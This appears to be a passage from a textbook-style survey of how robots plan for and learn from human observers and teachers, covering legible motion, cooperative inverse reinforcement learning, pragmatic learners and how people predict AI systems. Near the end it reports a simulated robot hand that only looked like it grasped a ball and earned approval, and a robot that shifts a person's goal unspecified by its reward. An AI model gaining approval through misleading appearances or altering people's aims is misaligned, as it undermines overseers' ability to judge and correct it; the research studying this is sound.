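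In a new experiment with 80 people, informing a partner meant losing points. Players lost 1 point per step and 10 per red tile, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Strong green tiles moved a player two squares forward instead of one three quarters of the time, while weak ones did so a quarter of the time. Players in the showing group had to convey whether the green tiles were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on their partner's answer.

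A player can convey this by jumping repeatedly and letting the partner count the results, or by jumping over a red tile. The red-tile jump risks an average loss of 2.5 points if the green tiles are strong and 7.5 points if they are weak, so someone who takes it seems to expect it to work. The partner can infer this even if the jump fails, but only by reasoning about what the player was trying to do. In simulations, a demonstrator who planned for a partner who reasons this way took more risky jumps than one who was only doing the task, while a demonstrator who expected the partner to learn from results alone did not.

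People who were showing made 0.71 more jumps per round than the other group, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is better evidence than the tile experiment that people plan for an observer who infers intentions, because here they risked losses to communicate. The showing also worked, more than doubling the odds of a correct answer among 320 new observers. A simulated observer that treated all the behaviour as ordinary made a modest gain too, ending with 8 percentage points more belief in the right answer.

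### Moving so that the goal is clear early

Robots can plan in the same way. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Neat handwriting in a friend's diary, for example, would be legible but not predictable, because neat writing takes effort and is meant for other readers.

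The method assumes that the observer expects efficient movement, for example a hand that goes straight to what it wants. Let c(q, G) be the cost of the cheapest path from position q to target G. If the hand started at S and is now at Q, the observer's belief that it is heading for G is approximately

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(c(S, G) − c(Q, G)) × P(G)

The exponent measures how much closer the hand has come to the target, and P(G) is the observer's prior. A path's legibility score is the average probability the observer assigns to the true target along the way, with more weight on early moments. The robot starts from the most efficient path and adjusts it step by step to raise this score.

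Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, found that the resulting path looks like the exaggeration animators use, although nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate. If the target is on the right, the path bulges to the right, away from the other object.

### Two objects and three observers

Suppose a robot's hand starts in the middle of a table edge. Two objects stand 40 cm ahead, one 15 cm to the left and the other 15 cm to the right, and the robot wants the one on the right. The observer expects short paths and penalises each 5 cm of movement by one point. After the hand has moved 10 cm forward on a straight path to the right-hand object, it is 2.14 points closer to that object and 1.47 points closer to the other. The difference is 0.67, so the movement multiplies the observer's odds in favour of the right-hand object by exp(0.67),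 or 1.95.

The robot could also swing its hand out to the right first. Suppose that when the hand is 10 cm forward, it is 10 cm to the right on a slight bend and 20 cm to the right on a wide one. From there it goes straight to the object. The table shows how strongly three observers believe in the true target when the hand is 10 cm forward.

| Observer's prior for the right-hand object | Straight path (42.7 cm) | Slight bend (44.6 cm) | Wide bend (52.8 cm) |
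|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Suppose the robot takes the shortest path that leaves the observer at least 80 per cent sure by this point. It doesn't need to exaggerate its movement for someone who already expects it to take the right-hand object. It needs a detour of about 2 cm for someone with no expectation, and about 10 cm for someone who expects it to take the left-hand object.

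With more objects, the prior can also determine whether exaggeration helps. If a third object is 45 cm to the right of the centre and the observer has equal priors on all three, the wide bend makes the hand seem to be heading for the new object. The observer's belief in the true target is then 0.14, compared with 0.44 on the straight path. But if the observer knows that the robot can't lift the third object, that object's prior is zero and the wide bend gives 0.96, as before. Dragan and Srinivasa note that people's views of what a robot can do would enter the formula through the prior.

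The researchers tested legible motion with 432 people online, using a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants watched a video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the target. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. Legible paths scored slightly higher on average than predictable ones (6.75 versus 5.73, p = 0.019).

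Other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The efficient path matched better for the dot but not for HERB. In a follow-up, five people each described a different movement they expected from HERB. One thought its hand was so big that it would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to push against that object for support. The assumption that people expect the shortest path therefore fails for a complicated robot, and so does the calculation, based on that assumption, of what will surprise or inform them.

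These were videos, but Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports a test in which people worked with a physical robot. Predictable and legible motion improved their task performance, trust and comfort.

### When exaggeration looks like ordinary behaviour

In the formula for the reaching hand, the cost of the movement so far cancels out because it is the same for every target. However strange the path, the imagined observer only judges which of the listed targets it fits best. In the two-object example that Dragan and Srinivasa analysed, a wider swing therefore always improves the score, and without a limit the robot would swing out ever further. But a real observer may start to think of explanations that aren't on the list, such as a broken arm.

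Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap how inefficient the path may become. To find out where the cap should be, they showed 297 people one of seven paths of a moving dot, from perfectly efficient to extremely exaggerated. The score for early, correct guesses rose up to the middle path and then stopped rising. The researchers had expected it to fall, but many people who saw the most extreme path had guessed in the first moments, before it became confusing. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and then had to name the target. Those who saw the middle path were the most confident (p = 0.03 for differences between the three paths tested), and those who saw the extreme path were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither target (p < 0.001).

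When the robot is teaching reward weights, the misleading explanation may already be among the learner's hypotheses. A learner who thinks the penalty for mud is small sees the robot take the four-step detour and raises their belief in the true penalty from 0.10 to 0.19. But their belief that the penalty is 5 points rises from 0.10 to 0.53, because a robot with that penalty would normally make this detour, so the learner has replaced one mistake with another. A walk through the same mud would then partly correct the new mistake and raise belief in the true penalty to 0.26, whereas two honest walks would have cut it to 0.07. The correction requires a teacher who keeps track of the learner's beliefs and has time for another demonstration.

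If the teacher can choose the street, the robot doesn't need to exaggerate. On the street where the detour takes only two steps, the robot's best route raises this learner's belief in the true cost just as much, and raises their belief in a cost of 5 far less. Departing from the best route makes most sense when the robot can't choose its surroundings, or when the observer has few other explanations for what they see.

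## Learners who know they are being taught

Ho and colleagues modelled demonstrators who plan for a learner that takes their actions as ordinary behaviour. A learner who realises that the demonstrator is teaching can conclude more from the same actions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement to a goal when crossing the grass would have been just as quick. A person who only wanted to reach the goal might do this even if walking on the grass were allowed, but a person teaching the robot the rules would then have crossed the grass to show that it was. A robot that knows the person is teaching can therefore conclude that it should keep off the grass.

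A pragmatic learner, usually a robot, takes into account that the person it learns from may be acting in order to teach. Milli and Dragan call a person literal if they only pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they teach. A literal robot assumes that everyone is literal. A robot that wrongly guesses whether a person is teaching can misjudge what that person wants.

### A game in which only the person knows the reward

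Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends the Markov decision process to two players:

- The next state depends on both players' actions, with probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's.
- The reward depends on the state, both actions and some parameters θ, such as reward weights, which only the person knows.
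- Both players know the prior over θ.
- Both receive the same reward at every step.

Because the robot and the person share a reward in this game, the robot is rewarded when a person who wants coffee gets it. A robot that copied the person's reward function would instead try to get coffee for itself. The rules don't directly reward teaching or learning, which help only because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both players.

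Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to show that an expert demonstration is often not the best one. In the game, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts with a uniform prior on θ and assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most.

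| The person makes | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | Staples are worth more | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | Both are worth the same | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | Paperclips are worth more | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert makes two staples, which are worth 1.02, and the total comes to 46.9. Making one of each earns only 1.00 at first but raises the total to 51. One of each is the person's best choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while an expert would choose it only at exactly 0.5. The robot's belief about the person is therefore wrong, but the robot would make the same items if it knew the person's real rule, so neither player has a reason to change.

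They also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot inferred the reward weights by the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The expert took the path with the highest reward. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

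w · φ(τ) − η‖φ_w − φ(τ)‖²

where w holds the true weights, φ(τ) holds the path's feature totals, and φ_w holds the totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with those weights. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to bring the two sets of totals closer. Because this robot learns by matching totals, a path with the expected totals leads it towards the right weights.

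Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, and the weights it inferred were closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001 for both). In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited both good areas, much like the teacher in Dragan's map example.

The robot lost least when it assumed the person was moderately reliable, with an intermediate rationality parameter. Too low a value makes any demonstration uninformative, as in the mud example. If the value is too high, many reward functions lead to the same path in the robot's model, so the demonstrator cannot show it which one is right. The simulated demonstrator knew exactly how the robot learned, something real people rarely know.

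### Two players who allow for each other

The robot in the office game could try to allow for the person's teaching. But the person might then plan for a robot that does so, the robot might allow for that, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid this regress by looking for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that already fit each other. The person chooses an action with probability

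P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

where b is the robot's current belief about θ and Q is the total reward the team can expect. This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the value of an action now includes its effect on the robot's belief. The robot uses the same formula as the likelihood when it updates b by Bayes' theorem. Each half depends on the other, because Q depends on how the robot will update, and the update depends on Q. The method works backwards from the end of the task and finds a matching pair at every step.

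This person informs the robot only as far as doing so helps the team, unlike the teacher that Shafto and colleagues modelled. The model assumes that the person can work out what the robot believes, for example from its behaviour.

In one kitchen example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot assumes that people act as if it already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad could then leave the spinach to the robot, so it keeps making salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup.

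With four possible recipes and a uniform prior, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each team would cook the right meal:

| Person's rationality parameter | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

These calculations assume that the person behaves exactly as the robot expects, so the second column is a best case. Even then, more than one convention can work. If someone can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, pressing blue to ask for red works as well as pressing blue to ask for blue, provided the person and the robot both expect it. Fisac and colleagues think people tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the equations don't require a robot to do the same.

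Exact solutions also become impractical when there are many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws on techniques for solving large games to address a Minecraft-like setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters.

### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of problems in which a short calculation gives the exact answer. They start with a person who ignores the robot and add one layer of reasoning at a time:

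1. H0 is a person who acts alone. They choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, as if the robot would never do anything.
2. R1 is a robot that learns from H0. It does ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and then acts on its belief, with some randomness.
3. H2 is a person who anticipates R1. They choose the action that will turn out best once R1 has interpreted it and responded.
4. R3 is a robot that interprets H2. It updates its belief using H2's choice probabilities, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

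Only R3 acts in the real world. The other three are steps in its reasoning.

In their example, two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block, then the robot adds another. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

Someone who acts alone has to place their block at the side if they want the wide shape, but is equally likely to place it at the side or on top if they want the tall one. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the person wants the wide shape, and it raises R1's belief in that shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A starting belief of 0.2 rises to only 0.33, so R1 puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, R1 adds one at the side, which also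 completes the tall shape.

A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it. This happens whenever the robot's prior for the wide shape is below one third, however reliable the robot thinks the person is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call R1 incorrigible in this situation, because nothing the person does will correct it.

H2 takes R1's response into account. The table gives the team's expected reward from each move when R1 has a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape and chooses its own moves with β = 1.

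| What the person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to prefer placing a block on top, because R1 is then more likely to finish the job correctly. If H2 never errs, only a person who wants the wide shape places a block at the side. When R3 sees this move, it can therefore be certain that the person wants the wide shape, even if it had thought that very unlikely.

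This certainty depends on how reliable R3 assumes the person to be. With the values in the table, if R3 assumes β = 5, seeing the person place a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71. If it assumes β = 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, and R3 builds the tall shape, as R1 would.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 are an optimal team, with no need for further levels, if the task meets two conditions. Each goal must have its own signalling actions, which are never the best choice for any other goal, and using them must not reduce the team's reward. The office-supply game fails the second condition because the person gives up a little reward to signal. When both conditions hold, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. These results come from proofs and calculations, without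 human participants.

### When the person isn't teaching

R3 has a weakness of its own. Someone who acts alone and wants the tall shape places their block at the side half the time, and R3 then builds the wide one. If 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, the robot's prior is correct and nobody makes random errors, the teams succeed this often:

| | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
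|---|---|---|
| Person who anticipates the robot (H2) | 80% | 100% |
| Person who acts alone (H0) | 80% | 60% |

Milli and Dragan had proved in 2019 that this ordering holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof compares the four pairs one step at a time:

1. With a pedagogic person, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its policy is by definition the best response to such a person.
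2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one, because they adjusted their behaviour to suit that robot.
3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because its policy is the best response to them.

A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher therefore never does better than one that takes a teacher literally, and it usually does worse. The theorem compares only these two mistakes, so it doesn't show that the literal robot is the better choice overall. In the block example, the pragmatic robot succeeds more often as long as more than half of people anticipate it.

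Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on human behaviour, using recordings from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each robot started with equal priors on the eight possible reward functions and guessed the most probable one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though chance could explain the difference. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the model exactly.

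One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the pedagogic model predicts. It described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways that reduce the literal robot's accuracy less.

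A more realistic model, in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions, predicted their behaviour much better than either the literal or the pedagogic model alone, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring rewards. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at revealing the goals behind it. Their proof uses abstract symbols, but it can be restated with nine cooks. Of the three who want soup, two start with the blender and one starts with the bread. Of the six who want salad, four start with the spinach and two start with the bread.

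The first model correctly predicts that a third of each group will start with bread. With equal priors on soup and salad, it gives the two goals equal probability when someone starts with bread. The second model wrongly predicts that two thirds of the salad cooks will start with bread. It predicts behaviour less well, but when someone starts with bread it gives salad a probability of two thirds, which is the true proportion. Its error makes up for an error in the prior, since salad is twice as common as soup. With the correct prior, the first model would be better at both predicting behaviour and inferring goals. Improving a learner's decision model can therefore make its conclusions worse if its prior over goals stays wrong.

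Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, someone who wants the wide shape can always get it from R3 but never from R1. This argument applies to people who work with the robot every day, since they can learn how it interprets their actions and take advantage of this. Milli and Dragan's argument applies to newcomers, who will probably act as if alone and are safer with the literal robot.

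### Learning how each person teaches

A robot doesn't have to decide in advance whether people are teaching. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give it a joint belief about what the person wants, θ, and how they teach, φ. When the person takes action u in state x, the robot updates both together:

new b(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) × P(u | x; θ, φ)

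Suppose that the robot in the grass example starts with equal priors on whether the grass is fine and on whether the person is literal or pedagogic. The person takes the pavement. A literal robot would give the grass a 33 per cent chance of being fine, and a pragmatic robot would give it no chance. The robot with a joint belief gives it 20 per cent, and also raises the probability that the person is literal from 50 to 60 per cent. If it later finds out that the grass was fine, it can conclude that this person wasn't teaching, and interpret their next walk as a literal person's.

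Losey and O'Malley simulated people teaching a robot to separate short screws from long ones by pointing at one short screw in each round. Some pointed at any short screw. Others pointed at roughly the longest one that still counted as short, which gives a much better idea of where the boundary lies. A robot that learned each person's style sorted more screws correctly over several rounds than robots that assumed a single style or kept giving each style the same probability. When 90 per cent of the simulated people used the more informative style but the robot's prior was 50 per cent, it still ended up sorting as well as a robot given everyone's style from the start.

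A larger test, described as a simulated user study, also involved no real people. Simulated demonstrators labelled every square of an eight-by-eight grid with a move, and their styles ranged from favouring neighbouring squares with low rewards (−1) to favouring those with high rewards (+1). The robot with a joint belief lost less reward than robots that assumed a fixed style, in all nine combinations of reward features and demonstrator reliability. It also did better when some of the demonstrators' moves were completely random. But the fixed-style robots assumed one of the two extremes. A robot that assumed a style of 0, the ordinary Boltzmann rule, would have been a stronger baseline.

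The evidence from real behaviour is less encouraging. Milli and Dragan report that estimating how pedagogic each person was made no difference on the human data. A joint belief can help only if the person's actual teaching style is close to one the robot considers. Losey and O'Malley also assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect how someone teaches, although people may well change their approach when they see the robot has misunderstood.

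### What the teacher thinks the robot knows

A teacher can't easily tell what a robot already believes if it watches in silence. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the robot signal what it expected its teacher to do next. The robot averages its predictions over all the reward functions it considers possible, picks the most probable action, and moves or looks towards that action's result, more quickly when it is more confident.

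In an online experiment, 87 people taught a simulated learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. There were three kinds of learner. One had a uniform prior, one started with a strong belief that everything goes in the nearest bin, and one couldn't perceive shape. Each person taught twice, first without feedback and then with it, and had the same kind of learner both times.

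Feedback helped most when the learner had the wrong prior. Teachers could see that it kept expecting objects to go in the nearest bin, so they showed it more objects from the outer ring, and it learned to sort more accurately. With a uniform prior, feedback made no significant difference to what the learner learned, but teachers judged its progress more accurately. The learner that couldn't perceive shape did worse with feedback. Its teachers gave it more examples of a rule it couldn't learn, although they came to a more realistic view of what it knew about that rule.

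The round with feedback always came second, so practice might explain part of the improvement. A smaller test gives some evidence against this. In it, 17 students taught a physical robot that started with the wrong prior and turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nobody told them what the gaze meant. The nine who worked it out taught better with feedback. The other eight, who thought the robot was nodding or watching the object, had just as much practice but did not improve. However, the students who understood the gaze may have been more attentive teachers in general.

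In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed a robot that estimates what its teacher thinks the robot knows. A teacher who underestimates the robot's knowledge will repeat lessons it has already learned. The robot could prevent this by saying how sure it is, with phrases such as "I know" or "I'm unsure if".

*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) reports a test of the idea in which people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example red in the first and blue in the second, with green allowed in either. The learner considered several models of its teacher, including ones with two common biases. One bias leads teachers to keep playing typical cards, such as more red and blue ones, instead of cards that would rule out other rules. The other leads them to expect the learner to talk about the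 rule being taught. When a teacher's cards suggested that the teacher was wrong about what the learner knew, the learner named the rule it thought the teacher had in mind and another it hadn't yet ruled out.

Thirty people each taught this learner and two simpler ones that didn't model the teacher's beliefs. To make the comparison fair, the simpler learners also sometimes made two statements about their own uncertainty. One of them did so when the full model would have, and the other did so at random moments. After two statements, people's next cards were more informative with the full model than with either simpler learner (p < 0.003 for both). Timing also helped. After single statements, which had the same form for every learner, the cards were more informative with the two learners that used the model's timing than with the one that used random timing.

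People also found the full model's feedback more useful, rating it 3.62 on average, compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they felt no more confident about what it had learned, their sessions were no shorter, and many said the three learners seemed the same. Callaghan and colleagues inferred the teachers' biases only from the cards the teachers played, so the extra statements may have helped for a simpler reason, such as reminding people of a rule they had forgotten to exclude.

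## The beliefs people bring to robots and AI systems

In the experiments with the delivery robot, both Lee and colleagues and Narayan used coloured shapes instead of showing mud, so that participants would not bring in their existing opinions. The aliens and disguised drugs in other experiments had a similar effect.

When everyone starts out equally ignorant, a difference between two groups is easier to attribute to the demonstrations. But people who disagree about whether mud clogs wheels have no reason to disagree about a yellow square. These studies therefore test how well a teacher can follow beliefs that form during a lesson, and are weak evidence about beliefs that people had before it. Even the expectations that Qian and colleagues had to overcome came from an earlier lesson in the laboratory.

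Disguising the objects doesn't remove every expectation. For example, people can still assume that a robot will try to finish its job. They have many more expectations outside the laboratory, and Narayan notes that people who use familiar robots such as vacuum cleaners often have a preconceived idea of how the robots will behave.

### What observers see in a robot that is still learning

In the first of two studies in *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people thought aloud while they watched recordings of a program learning to cross a frozen lake on a grid. Their comments fell mainly into four groups: the program's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

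One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function didn't include safety. The mistake is understandable, because falling through the ice ends an attempt, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit will also learn to avoid the holes. An observer who mistakes this caution for a goal will predict the agent's behavior correctly until a risky shortcut has a higher expected reward than the safe route.

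In the second study, 34 people watched simulations of a cleaning robot and of an arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. They saw each robot early, midway and late in its training, and answered questions on all four topics after every clip, which gave 816 answers. A briefing had described each robot's objectives and rewards, but people still thought the robots had other goals, such as mapping the room or finding out how far the arm could reach. Comments that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last clips. They mentioned machine learning explicitly in only eight cases.

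These answers suggest a decision model other than the Boltzmann rule, under which the agent already knows the value of each action and sometimes errs at random. Many observers thought the robot didn't yet know enough. Suppose a new delivery robot walks through mud on its first day when it could have taken a two-step detour. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule will lower its estimate of the mud penalty. An observer who thinks the robot hasn't found out about mud yet will learn little about the penalty and may expect a detour next week.

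The study is better evidence of what people can infer than of what they infer unprompted. The interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the questionnaire included questions about its goals and knowledge. Such questions encourage people to describe the agent as having a mind.

### What people expect of a language model

People who use a language model mostly need to predict what it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these predictions. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers call the rule that links what people see to their revised estimate the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks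 in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. The trained BERT model predicted that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would make people doubt the AI system's knowledge of chemistry, while a right answer would have little effect.

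One might reasonably judge a student's other abilities from the questions they can answer, but this can go wrong with a machine, because different things may be difficult for it. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then asks the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the weaker model gets everything right because the user gives it only arithmetic.

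They tested whether more capable models mislead people more, using eight real models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 (since superseded). GPT-4 was the best match for the expectations of people who would use a model whenever they thought it was more likely to be right than wrong, and the worst match for people who needed to be 99 per cent sure. But the differences were tiny. For the cautious users, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. It was 38 per cent for GPT-4 and 39 per cent for the best-matched model. The evidence for the effect is weak, both because the differences are so small and because the beliefs were BERT's predictions for 500 pairs of questions.

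Later work suggests that people predict an AI system's behavior by starting from what they know about other people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o, also since superseded, would choose in a series of economic decisions. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants were much more accurate when predicting other people's choices, although they relied on their own preferences to a similar degree. One's own preferences are a useful prior for predicting other people, but they were a poor one for predicting this model.

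It is less clear how much such expectations affect what people do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether people would bid less to use a tool that failed on easy tasks than one that failed on hard tasks. The type of error changed how well people expected the tool to perform, but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. An exploratory analysis found the effect mainly among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. This could be because they had weaker prior beliefs, which new evidence shifts more easily, but it needs a dedicated test.

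### Fitting the way a person's beliefs change

Teaching people about a robot also requires knowing how fast their beliefs change. Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate in their particle filter by trial. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recordings of people learning to estimate the whole rule by which their beliefs change.

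They write θₜ for what the person believes at time t, for example about how strongly a robot arm responds to commands. The next belief depends on the initial belief and on everything the person has seen and done since:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, states seen so far, actions taken so far)

Nobody can observe θ, so the researchers infer it from the person's actions:

1. Start with a guess at the initial belief and at the rule f.
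2. Apply the rule to a recording, which gives an estimated belief at every moment.
3. Calculate how probable each of the person's actions was, assuming that they chose almost optimally given their belief at that moment.
4. Adjust the guesses to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeat.

The third step would normally require solving a new planning problem at every moment. Tian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the machine responds linearly to commands and that costs are quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's best action. The rule f is a neural network, so it can represent many ways of learning, including ones that aren't Bayesian.

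A robot can plan its actions with the person's belief as part of the state. In the teaching version, the robot loses reward when the person's belief is far from the truth and when the robot overrides the person's commands. In simulations, this robot corrected false beliefs almost as fast as one that knew the person's true learning rule. In the robot-arm task, it never stopped intervening with a simulated learner that ignored small surprises.

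To test this with people, the researchers first recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm around four targets with hand gestures. The arm's software made it drift to one side. Another ten people then steered the arm with and without teaching, with a different direction of drift each time. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. People's commands were closer to the ideal ones with teaching than without (p = 0.001), although they didn't feel they performed better (p = 0.69) or understood the robot better (p = 0.30).

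The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the fitted learning rule, because the study didn't test a robot that exaggerated the drift without using that rule. The robot also shared control throughout the teaching sessions, so people might not have kept their advantage when steering alone. The method has the same difficulty as other attempts to infer beliefs from behaviour. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person plans only a few steps ahead, the network will attribute their actions to a false belief, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways.

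The same equations apply when θ is a goal. In another simulation, a person wanted to put an object in a tray without noticing that it was full, and the robot steered them towards preferring the tray that had room. This is helpful if the robot is right about the trays. But a robot that plans this way changes what the person is trying to do, even though its reward function doesn't specify that change.

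### When the learner doesn't see what matters

A learner can also lack a feature altogether. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row. From left to right, each visit to a cell is worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell.

An expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells, which eventually earns 0.75 points per step on average. A learner that copies what it can see of this behaviour might go to the left-hand end and lose 0.75 points per step. Averaged over all starting cells, the two policies visit the middle cell equally often, so the learner can't tell them apart, however many demonstrations of the expert's policy it sees.

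If the teacher can only give demonstrations, a worse policy is safer to show. For example, moving back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right earns 0.25 points per step. The learner might still choose the mirror image of this policy, but would then lose only 0.25 points per step.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk. Scale the true reward weights w to length one, and let A be the matrix that turns the true features into those the learner sees. The teaching risk is

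ρ = the largest value of w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Each such v is a change in the features that the learner can't detect, so ρ is the length of the part of w hidden from the learner. If the learner's feature totals match the teacher's in every way it can detect, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their true feature totals, so at ρ = 0 the learner does as well as the teacher.

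The delivery robot's weights of −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging and −1 for a step become −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21 when scaled to length one. The risk then depends on which features the learner knows about:

| Features the learner sees | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Steps | 0.98 |
| Steps and mud | 0.74 |
| Steps and recharging | 0.64 |
| Steps, mud and recharging | 0 |

Their algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that lowers the risk most, and then gives demonstrations. For a learner who only knows about steps, it would add recharging first and mud second. Adding a feature might mean installing a sensor on a machine or pointing out to a person that recharging matters. The algorithm chooses from a fixed list because a teacher who could convey any combination of features could tell the learner the reward function directly.

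Choosing features by risk isn't always the most useful approach, because the risk depends on the weights and not on what the streets contain. In a town without recharging points, the algorithm would still start with recharging, although only mud could affect the robot's route. The teacher could instead simulate what the learner would do with each new feature and choose the feature with the best result. In tests on simulated grids, this did slightly better than choosing by risk, but it took much longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. Both methods did better than adding features at random.

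Participants in the studies by Lee and colleagues learned all the relevant features at the start, so in theory their teaching risk was zero. A teacher outside the laboratory would first have to find out what each person notices. Haug and colleagues assume the teacher already knows this, and they didn't test their method on people.

### Feedback on what someone thinks happened

People judge a machine's behaviour by what they believe it did. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so people approved. A learner that takes this approval literally will conclude that people want the hand in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes attributing the approval to the grasp that people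 thought they saw.

Their human belief model has four parts:

- The feature set contains everything the person cares about.
- The ontology, λ(ξ), gives the true strength of each feature in a piece of behaviour ξ.
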